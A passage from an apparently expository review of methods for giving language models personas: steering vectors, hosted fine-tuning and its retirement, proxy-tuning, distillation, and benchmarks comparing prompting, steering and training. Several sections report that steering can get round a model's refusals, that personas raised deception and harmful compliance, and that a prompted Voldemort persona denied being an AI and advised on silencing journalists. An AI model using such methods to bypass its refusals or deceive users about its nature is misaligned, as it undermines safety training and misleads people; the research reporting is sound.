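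Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, published in October, use this connection to convert adapters into steering vectors. They ask how fast the activation at a chosen layer begins to change as the adapter's strength s rises from zero. For several adapters, the approximation is

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

where v₁ is the rate of change of h with respect to s₁ at s = 0, averaged over many prompts. Suppose that an adapter at 1% strength moves an activation from (1, 3, 1) to (1.02, 2.99, 1.02). The rate of change is then (2, −1, 2), the same as the warmth vector in the earlier example. At full strength, the approximation predicts (3, 2, 3). If the adapter actually produces (2.6, 2.1, 3.3), the difference is the error.

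The error has two sources. First, the approximation is a straight line, but the activation may curve as the strength rises. By Taylor's theorem, this part of the error is at most half the maximum curvature times the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the limit to a quarter or less. Second, the rate of change varies from prompt to prompt, but the steering vector is a single average. Ordinary steering methods provide no comparable estimate of their error.

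Kunda and colleagues also change the way adapters combine in order to reduce both errors. For two adapters, the weight change becomes

s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + η s₁s₂R

The last term is a correction that disappears when either adapter is off. R is trained first, so that the combined model's token probabilities match a blend of the separate adapters' probabilities. A value of η between 0 and 1 is then chosen, partly to keep the curvature low.

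Their tests used three writing styles instead of personality traits: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They trained an adapter for each style on three small models and tried every combination, steering at one layer. A classifier checked whether each answer showed the requested styles. The figures are the average percentage of requests the model satisfied.

| Model | First-Order Steering | Best other steering method |
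|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 31.3 |

First-Order Steering averaged 46.4% over the three models, compared with 30.3% for the best single competitor. Almost all of that lead comes from Qwen. The merged adapters reached 79.9%, so the conversion lost much of the effect. The loss was largest for analogies, where the rate fell from 74.8% to 19.8%. An analogy has to shape a whole answer, which a constant push at one layer may not be able to do. Because the adapters acted at every layer, the comparison can't separate the loss caused by the straight-line approximation from the loss caused by steering at only one layer.

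The method still requires access to the weights, and someone must first train the adapters, in this case on about 10,000 examples per style. The resulting vectors come from training data instead of prompted answers, and the user can combine them by simple addition.

The draft on 134 traits also suggests that training and prompting push a model in related, though far from identical, directions. It compared how each trait's adapter and each trait's prompt changed the activations of the same model. The two moved the activations about equally far. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.60 when the trait was the same and 0.34 when it was different, where 1 would mean identical directions. The adapters and prompts came from the same constitutions, so some of the agreement may reflect shared wording. Using independently written constitutions would make the test stricter.

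## Changing a model whose weights someone else holds

Most of the training experiments described so far used models the researchers had downloaded. Hosted fine-tuning can also give a closed model a new default character, but the customer has little control over how the training works and can lose the model when the company retires it.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

The customer starts by writing example conversations. Mistral AI's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* describes a typical format, a text file with one conversation per line and each message labelled as the user's or the assistant's. To train the patient maths tutor, one line might pair a student's "I give up" with the reply "Which was the last line that made sense?" Training raises the probability of only the assistant's words, so the model learns to write like the tutor and not the student.

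The customer then uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts a job. The provider sets most of the training details. Mistral's customers could adjust only the number of training steps and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When the job ends, the customer gets a private model name to use in requests to the tuned model.

Google Cloud offers three ways to train its closed Gemini models. Supervised fine-tuning takes hundreds to thousands of examples, and Google recommends it for a particular style or tone, among other things. Preference tuning takes pairs of better and worse replies, as DPO does, and Google suggests it for conversational tone. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can work with a few dozen prompts.

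The customer chooses how to score the replies and can, for example, use a Gemini model that follows a rubric. A customer could use a trait rubric like those researchers use for evaluation, add a second rubric for coherence, and train directly for high scores on both. But this would also teach the model the judge's biases. Because judges' verbosity ratings depend heavily on word count, a customer who rewarded terseness might get short replies that people still find wordy.

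These tools cover much of the Open Character Training recipe, but not all of it. The recipe uses preference tuning followed by supervised tuning. Google's overview of multi-stage tuning doesn't list that order, though it does list supervised tuning followed by more supervised tuning or by reinforcement learning. The customer also can't add the extra terms that Maiya and colleagues put into the DPO loss.

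Running a Gemini model tuned to have a persona often costs more than describing the persona in a prompt. Google lists lower running costs as an advantage of tuning, because the prompt no longer has to contain long instructions. But according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, tuned models from Gemini 3 onwards cost 1.5 times as much to run as the ordinary ones. If a request and its reply total 1,000 tokens without a persona description, and all tokens have the same price, the tuned model costs as much as 1,500 ordinary tokens. A prompt is therefore cheaper if the persona description is shorter than 500 tokens. The longest personas that Hu and colleagues tested had about 150 tokens.

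### What the customer cannot do

Google's services train an adapter, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* includes a setting for its size. But the adapter stays on Google's machines, so the customer can't halve its strength, invert it or add it to another adapter, all of which Baines and colleagues did with their Big Five adapters. The nearest substitute is a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the service saves partway through training. An early checkpoint often shows a weaker form of the character, so the customer can choose among a few intensities but can't reverse the trait.

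The customer also can't access the model's activations, so they can't compute a steering vector or use the Assistant Axis to watch for drift. Nor can they confine the training to chosen layers. They can still judge the tuned model's replies and write a system prompt for it.

A more serious limit is that a tuned model depends on a base model the provider can shut down. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in a live product asked Google what to do when the base model shut down on 17 June 2026. At the time, Google offered no supervised tuning for any Gemini 3 model. Google made it generally available on 19 October, but only for the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models. A customer in this position can reuse the training examples on another model, but has to pay for a new training run and test the character again.

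### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. The dates below come from OpenAI's current retirement schedule and from an earlier version, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start one |
| 2 July 2026 | The same applies to organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
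| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI said in May that it would keep serving existing tuned models until it retired their base models, and in October it announced the last of the retirement dates. A customer who trains a character into GPT-4.1 on 5 January will therefore be able to use it for nine days, until 14 January. These four models appear to be the last ones that OpenAI's customers could tune, so its standard service will probably have no tuned language models after that date.

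There are two possible ways to keep a tuned model past OpenAI's shutdown date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity beyond that date. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and sets its own dates. According to a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft will serve tuned GPT-4o until 31 March 2027 and tuned GPT-4.1 for a year after training on it ends. In June, Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 base model. If it has kept to that date, tuned versions should run until October 2027.

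*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses therefore require fine-tuning. A year earlier, OpenAI had compared fine-tuning to a tailored suit and an ordinary model to an off-the-rack one.

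Some developers who build characters disagree. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to build characters wrote that "a prompt and RAG isn't enough for a solid/consistent personality". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, looks up relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. The developer gave no measurements, and GPT-4.1 is older than the models OpenAI had in mind.

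Research gives each side some support. Serapio-García and colleagues could control personality through prompts much more precisely in larger models, which favours OpenAI's argument. But following an instruction at the start of a conversation is different from staying in character, and Leins and colleagues included GPT-5.5 in their study of fading personas. Comparing a prompted GPT-5.5 with a tuned one over long conversations would be a good test, but outsiders cannot run it because OpenAI never opened GPT-5.5 to self-serve tuning. A developer noted in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that supervised tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants.

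*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises a different objection, that the large labs increasingly train models for a few main uses, such as coding, and for their own harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. The post argues that this makes the models less adaptable elsewhere. If so, customers with unusual needs will have more reason to fine-tune just as the option disappears. The concern is plausible but not an established trend, since the post's evidence is one developer's trouble getting GPT and Claude models to behave as wanted in an open-source harness.

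### What other providers offer

Google, Amazon and Mistral still train models for customers, but on different terms.

| Provider | Models | Training offered |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised tuning on all four; reinforcement learning on 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and several Llama models | Fine-tuning on examples; reinforcement learning, first on Nova 2 Lite |
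| Mistral | Custom models for companies that sign up to its Forge programme | Further pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning |

Google is still adding models that customers can tune. It added supervised tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The entries for the new Gemini 4 models list many features, but not tuning.

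Amazon's list is longer, but parts of it are old. The only Claude model in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Amazon added reinforcement learning in December 2025, first for Nova 2 Lite, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025). Amazon also sells deeper training called Nova Forge, but VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge AWS gives companies a path* reports that it works only with Nova models.

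Mistral has deprecated its self-serve fine-tuning. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* describes the replacement for large customers, which can involve every stage of training and leaves the resulting models under the customer's control. That removes the main weakness of hosted fine-tuning, but Mistral designed the programme for companies and governments, not for a developer with a few hundred example dialogues.

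Hosted fine-tuning therefore remains available mainly for smaller or older closed models. Someone who wants a particular character from the strongest Claude, GPT or Gemini model generally has to use a prompt.

### Tinker: remote training with the customer's own loss function

Other companies offer remote training of open-weight models. Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, gives its customers much more control than an upload service does. They write the training program themselves and run it on an ordinary computer, while Tinker's machines do the heavy computation. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four functions that connect the two:

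- `sample` generates text from the current model.
- `forward_backward` works out how the weights should change to reduce the loss.
- `optim_step` makes that change.
- `save_state` stores the progress so far.

The customer can also train with a new loss function without sending it to the server, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains. The server computes the log-probabilities of the training text and returns them. The customer's program computes the loss and its rate of change with respect to each log-probability, then sends those rates back. The server uses them to update the weights.

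The earlier DPO example shows the exchange. Partway through training, the student had log-probabilities of −110 for the humorous answer and −70 for the plain one, and σ was 0.88. The DPO loss changes at a rate of −0.1 × (1 − 0.88) = −0.012 with respect to the first number and +0.012 with respect to the second. The server then takes a step to reduce

−0.012 × log π(humorous) + 0.012 × log π(plain)

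At the current weights, this sum has the same gradient as the full DPO loss, so it produces the same training step. The customer's program repeats the calculation at the next step with new log-probabilities. The extra pass through the model adds 50% more computation and can make each step take up to three times as long.

A researcher can reproduce far more of the character-training literature with Tinker than with an upload service. For instance, Maiya and colleagues' additional reward for the teacher's answer needs only log-probabilities. Tinker's published recipes also include on-policy distillation, which is close to the method Dhoot and colleagues used for their risk-averse models.

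Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, and its custom losses receive log-probabilities, not activations. A researcher therefore could not use them to train Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method, which matches activations directly. But Thinking Machines Lab lets customers download the trained adapter, and the base models are open. Customers can therefore scale the adapter, combine it with others or steer the model on rented hardware, and they can keep using the character after Tinker retires the model.

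The models in the catalogue have from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, while most of the persona experiments described so far used models of 4 to 70 billion. Small research groups could therefore test, without buying hardware, whether those results hold in much larger models. Fireworks AI divides the work in the same way, computing the loss on the customer's machine and training the model on remote ones. Amazon has a more conventional service for open models. In March 2026, it added models up to gpt-oss-120b, with supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

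### Proxy-tuning

A customer who can't train a large closed model might train a small open one and transfer the effect. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) does this at the last step of text generation, with two copies of a small model, one tuned and one untuned. It adds the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

new logit = large model's logit + α × (tuned small model's logit − untuned small model's logit)

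In terms of probabilities, this means

P_new(token) ∝ P_large(token) × [P_tuned(token) / P_untuned(token)]^α

The arithmetic resembles classifier-free guidance, with a pair of small models in place of a pair of prompts. Suppose someone has tuned the small model to be cheerful, and the next word can only be one of three. With α = 1 and invented probabilities, the calculation is

| Next word | Large model | Small model, untuned | Small model, tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Result |
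|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 70% | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 35% |
| splendid | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3 | 60% |
| acceptable | 10% | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |

Setting α to 0.5 gives "splendid" a probability of 38%, and setting it to 2 gives 90%, so α works like the strength of an adapter. Where the two small models assign the same probabilities, as they might for the capital of France, the ratio is 1 and the large model's answer does not change. The method is attractive mainly because the small model can supply the manner while the large one supplies the knowledge.

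*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* used a pair of 7B models to shift the output of the base version of Llama 2 70B, closing 88% of the gap between that base model and Meta's own chat-tuned 70B model. It transferred the effects of general post-training, not a persona. Tone should transfer at least as easily, since it depends on many small word choices, but that is a guess. A value such as honesty may depend on judgement that the small models lack.

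All three models must have the same vocabulary so that their logits refer to the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by predicting text byte by byte instead of token by token. A pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models could then shift the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, which is from another family. The combination consistently did better than both the Llama base model and the small tuned model.

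The method also needs the large model's probabilities at every token, a requirement that is harder to meet because many commercial services do not return them. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, argue that providers should return them so that developers can adapt closed models more powerfully than prompts allow. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) says that methods of this type often cannot work on black-box systems because they need access to model internals.

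Partial access to the probabilities makes the method much less useful. If a service returns only the five most likely tokens and "splendid" is the fortieth, the customer doesn't know what probability to multiply. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* applied the method to GPT-3.5 with only the top five, but on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. For free text, the customer would also have to choose each token on their own machine and send the growing reply back to get the next probabilities, so a 300-token reply would take about 300 requests.

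The proxy is also trained without any information about the large, closed model. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) describes this as a trade-off. Training the proxy separately saves calls to the closed model, but the proxy cannot learn to correct that model's particular tendencies. If the closed model is already very cheerful, adding the proxy's full shift may make it absurdly cheerful.

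### Remote access to activations

A developer could let outsiders steer a closed model without giving them its weights. An outsider would submit contrasting sets of prompts, receive the average activations for each set, and use them to compute a vector v. The outsider would then send a prompt, a layer number, v and a strength α, and the server would add αv at that layer and return the text. Monitoring would require less access, because the server could return a single number per reply, the dot product of the reply's activations with a chosen axis.

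Engineering is not the main obstacle to letting customers read and edit the activations of a hosted model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project at Northeastern University, has run such a service for open-weight models too large for most laboratories to host. Charnock and colleagues discuss similar access to closed models for people who test them for dangerous capabilities, not for ordinary customers. Neither Google's tuning methods nor Tinker's four functions include reading or editing activations.

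Developers have reason to be cautious, because detailed activations could reveal more about a model's design than token probabilities do, and steering can get round a model's refusals, as it partly did in the *DIAL* experiments. A provider could reduce the first risk by returning only averages or dot products, and the second by offering only a fixed set of approved vectors. An approved vector for warmth would help a company that wants a warmer assistant, but not a researcher who wants to study a new trait.

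### Copying a character into an open model

The remaining option is to train an open model to imitate the closed one playing the character. The customer prompts the closed model to play the character, collects its answers to several thousand questions, and trains the open model on them without the persona prompt. This is the distillation step of Open Character Training with a closed teacher, and it requires only text from that teacher. Google sells a similar process, which Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes as tuning a smaller open student on the outputs of a larger teacher.

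The customer ends up with weights they can keep, scale and inspect. The student can still pick up the teacher's habits along with the character. Baines and colleagues' remedy is to have the teacher write both answers in each training pair, which should work with a closed teacher too. Dhoot and colleagues' method is much harder to use with a closed teacher, because the teacher would have to return probabilities for text that the student wrote. Copying the character doesn't copy the closed model's abilities, so a small tutor trained this way may ask patient questions and still get the algebra wrong.

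The terms of use in force in 2025 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using the services or their outputs to develop competing models. A new general-purpose chatbot would clearly count as competing, but a small model that plays one character in a game might not, so a customer should get an answer from the provider before collecting the data.

A provider can also cut off a customer it does not trust. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced plans to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, the new owner, would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. That dispute involved a large competitor and past contracts, so it is weak evidence of how strictly OpenAI treats small customers. Using an open-weight teacher, as Maiya and colleagues did with GLM 4.5 Air, avoids the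 problem if the model's licence allows training on its outputs.

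## Which method produces the persona, and which keeps it

Prompting, steering and training each do best in some experiments, but the experiments often measure different things. Some test how strongly a trait shows when the model answers ordinary questions. Others also check whether the answer is still relevant and coherent, and a few test whether the persona lasts through a long conversation or holds up against a user who tries to break it. A model playing a patient maths tutor could pass one test and fail the others. It might ask gentle questions about the wrong equation, or stay patient for ten messages and then give the student the solution when they beg.

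### How strongly the trait shows

Bas and Novak (2025) compared prompting and steering on 50 behaviours, from neuroticism to impersonating Marie Curie, in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. To prompt the same model, they gave it the words "You are", a description of the persona, and the question. GPT-4.1 scored the trait from 0 to 100.

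| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. To play Curie, a model has to recall facts such as her discovery of radium. Her name in a prompt helps the model recall what it learned about her in pretraining, while a steering vector has to produce the whole persona by shifting the model's activations in a single direction.

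This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that steering at one layer is too weak for a complicated character. The results are also hard to reconcile. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, the social types reached some of the highest peak scores and the personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the order in the table. A vector trained across all layers, like Heyman and Vandeputte's, would be a better test. If it also failed on Curie, missing knowledge would be the more likely cause.

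Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it, so their study is evidence only about prompting and steering.

Steering did especially well on some kinds of misbehaviour. It raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above those of prompted GPT-4.1, perhaps because safety training makes a model resist a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they didn't compare steering with prompting. In Qwen3-8B, steering added an average of 42 points to hyperbole and 41 to impoliteness across the layers they tried. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27 points.

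Results for a single trait can also differ between models. *The Steerable Self* compares three ways of steering the Big Five in small Llama models. Adding a difference-in-means vector raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. The other two methods did not work reliably: using the direction that a trained classifier relies on to detect the trait, and removing a direction from the activations. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, which appears to come from the same project, Sheta found that agreeableness and extraversion were the easiest traits to steer and that neuroticism was hard to raise or lower. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, *PERSONA*'s vector sharply raised nervousness.

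Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tested training in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*. Their prompt showed the model example answers for all five traits and told it to adopt one trait strongly. They trained a rank-64 adapter for each trait and tried steering on the smaller model. A classifier measured how often the trait appeared. The table gives the increase over the unmodified model, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

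| Trait | Gemma-2-2B, examples | Gemma-2-2B, adapter | Gemma-2-2B, steering | Llama-3-8B, examples | Llama-3-8B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
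| Average | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Handa and colleagues conclude that adapters give the strongest personality, but the adapters' whole lead comes from agreeableness. Without that trait, the prompt averages 0.73 on both models, while the adapters average 0.68 and 0.70. The adapters may also have benefited from the choice of classifier, which came from the same earlier project as their training data. All methods gained little on openness because the models already showed it by default.

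Steering performs far worse in this table, but that depends partly on how carefully the researchers set its strength. Two studies with overlapping teams at the University of Southern California reached different results for roughly this reason. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on four models and found prompting the most consistently effective. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) used a similar steering method and found that it beat a standard personality prompt on 11 of 14 models.

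Blas and colleagues changed the way they searched for the best strength. Activations are much larger at some layers than at others, so adding a vector of length 1 might have a strong effect at one layer and almost none at another. They measured strength in units of half the distance between the average activation for a trait and the average for its opposite:

v = (mean with the trait − mean with its opposite) / 2

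In the earlier warmth example, the averages were (4, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 1), so v is (1, −0.5, 1). Adding one unit of v to the midpoint, (3, 1.5, 2), gives the warm average. The researchers increased the strength one unit at a time until the text stopped being fluent, instead of trying a short list of values chosen in advance. For openness in Gemma 3 12B, the best setting was eight units, far beyond the average for text that showed the trait.

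GPT-5.1 rated, out of 10, how well each method could produce both ends of the Big Five traits. Steering scored higher than the prompt on Llama-3.1-8B (9.1 to 8.7) and Olmo-3.1-32B (8.5 to 7.3). The prompt scored higher on Gemma 3 27B (9.0 to 7.5) and Gemma 3 4B. On Gemma 3 1B, steering hardly worked.

The result shows that poor tuning can make steering look worse than it is. But Blas and colleagues searched at length for the best layer and strength for steering, while the prompt followed a fixed, published recipe. The answers were also at most 64 tokens long and always began with "I would", and the fluency check rated grammar, not relevance. A vector that does better than the prompt in this test could still make a longer answer worse, such as a page of maths tutoring.

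### Whether the answer is still any good

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, combined expression and quality in one score. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model had to work into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

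score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the question gets no credit.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
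| Steering vector trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting performs as well as the best trained method on the smaller model and much better on the larger one. This fits the expectation that prompts work better on more capable models, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

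The comparison also used little training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 72 example replies per concept, whereas Maiya and colleagues used about 14 million tokens per persona. A concept such as a bridge also differs from a persona, because a model can include the concept by mentioning it once but has to show a trait such as patience throughout an answer.

The same vectors were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Detecting text that contained a concept with the difference-in-means vector gave an AUC of 0.94, slightly better than asking a language model (0.93). A vector can therefore be good enough to monitor a persona even if adding it creates one poorly.

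Later work has improved on the low steering scores in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to the LoRA score with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into thousands of features. They used example data to choose and label the features. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors compared favourably with prompting on the same benchmark. The low scores therefore reflect both how researchers chose the vectors and the limits of steering.

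Steering's success on personality traits is less impressive given the quality of the answers in Bas and Novak's tests. Averaged over all 50 behaviours, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. The steered model often acted out the trait but strayed from the question. These averages include every steering strength tried, from 1 to 20, and quality was close to zero at the top of that range, so steering at a well-chosen strength probably did less damage. However, when Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at equal coherence, ordinary steering vectors still performed far worse than prompts.

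Banayeeanzade and colleagues' results show that the choice of test can change which method performs best. They made Llama-3.1-8B express emotions such as anger and joy, then used GPT-4o to check whether its open-ended answers showed the intended emotion and to rate their fluency and coherence out of 5.

| Method | Answers with the right emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
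| Vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Strong vector at all layers | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Strong steering at all layers conveys the emotion best, but the text it produces is barely usable. Prompting is the best choice if quality matters too. Human annotators checked a subset of the answers and ranked the methods in much the same order, so the judge's preferences probably do not explain the result. However, emotions are easier to recognise than most character traits, and the methods might differ less with a subtler persona.

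The type of test also matters for trained models. Models that Banayeeanzade and colleagues fine-tuned for extraversion did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but poorly in their answers to described situations and in their writing style. Using only the questionnaire would have made training look much better. A steering vector applied at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and the writing style. Prompts with examples pushed nearly every answer about a situation to the maximum score, which leaves no room for a character who is outgoing at parties and reserved at work.

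Handa and colleagues measured how each method affected general ability. The prompt lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU by 6 to 8 percentage points, and steering lowered it by 3 to 45. The adapters' effects ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 1. On the larger Llama-3-8B, neither the prompt nor the adapters lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, so the paper's conclusion that adapters harm performance is based mainly on one very small model.

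The 45-point loss came from the agreeableness vector. Unless Gemma-2-2B had started above 70%, that loss would put it below the 25% expected from guessing. The steered model was probably failing to give usable answers, which suggests that the steering strength was too high. Handa and colleagues had chosen the strengths for their effect on the trait. A user who tunes steering this way without also checking the answers is likely to choose a setting that does similar damage.

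Combining several vectors makes the problem worse. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors in combinations of up to four. Both the traits and the coherence weakened as the number of vectors rose, and none of the methods tried for combining them prevented this.

### When the user tries to break the persona

A persona can show clearly in every ordinary answer but disappear when the user asks the model to stop acting. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured whether the persona persists separately from how clearly it shows. They gave models the persona of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader or Marie Curie and scored each result from 0 to 1 on adoption depth and value drift. Adoption depth is high if the model says it is the character, denies being an AI or playing a role, and keeps to this under pressure. In one question,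 the researchers ask it to "step out of any character" and say who it really is. Value drift mainly measures how much the persona makes the model comply with harmful requests and give worse answers to moral questions.

These are the results for Voldemort on GPT-4.1:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to a special tag, with the tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
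| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the version with the system prompt gave advice in character. How a model introduces itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave.

The system prompt kept its lead when Berczi and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, which changed the depth scores by at most 0.01. Prompts that told the model to stay in character scored between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on the wording. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" alone still reached a depth of 0.85, but value drift fell from 0.64 to 0.18. Much of the change in behaviour therefore came from the instruction to answer in character. Fine-tuning on examples includes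 no such instruction, so the experiment compares different content as well as different methods.

The system prompt's success in *Personascope* seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, who found that prompted personas often broke when users told them to stop role-playing and that trained personas held up best. A LessWrong commenter raised this objection and asked whether the larger models in *Personascope* were better at obeying system prompts. That is possible, since Maiya and colleagues used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The training could also explain the different results, because *Personascope* uses narrow fine-tuning instead of the full Open Character Training recipe.

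Llama-3.3-70B would be a good model for testing whether character training also keeps a persona better than prompting does in larger models. It kept the prompted Voldemort persona at a depth of 0.96, and its weights are open, so a researcher could give it full character training and ask the trained and prompted versions the same questions. If the trained version kept the persona no better than the prompted one, the advantage that Maiya and colleagues found would probably be limited to small models.

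Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35 with the same system prompt. It rarely refused the questions about its identity but usually answered them as the Assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training makes the model resist other personas. If so, the result favours training, because the trained default survived a prompt that displaced the defaults of GPT-4.1 and Llama. The evidence is indirect, since nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude with a version without this training.

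Small changes to the questions also had large effects. When asked to step out of character and describe itself, the tag-dependent model said it was the character's subordinate aide 80% of the time if the question was leading, but never if it was open. Berczi and colleagues used the open versions for their main scores, but most of their results rest on eight samples per question. Only GPT-4.1 had fine-tuned versions, and only for Voldemort and Stalin.

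There is less evidence on how well steered personas hold up under pressure, and it is mixed. Steering held up much better than prompting on two of Maiya and colleagues' three models. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit descriptions of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode Big Five vectors, so a model steered to be introverted might become outgoing if the user asked for an outgoing reply. In some settings, such as customer service, the model resisted both the vectors and the prompts. Steering may have held up in the first study but not the second because the first told models to stop acting, while the second told them to act differently.

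### When the conversation gets long

Prompted personas fade over a conversation. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions lost much of their effect within eight rounds. They say a model's tendency to please the user may speed this up, because replies that suit the user can lead the model away from its role. Supporters of steering expect it to avoid this problem because the software adds the vector again at every token.

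In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested that expectation with six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. They computed each role's vector by subtracting the activations under the model's default prompt from those under the role prompt. A judge counted an answer as a success if it was fully in role and coherent.

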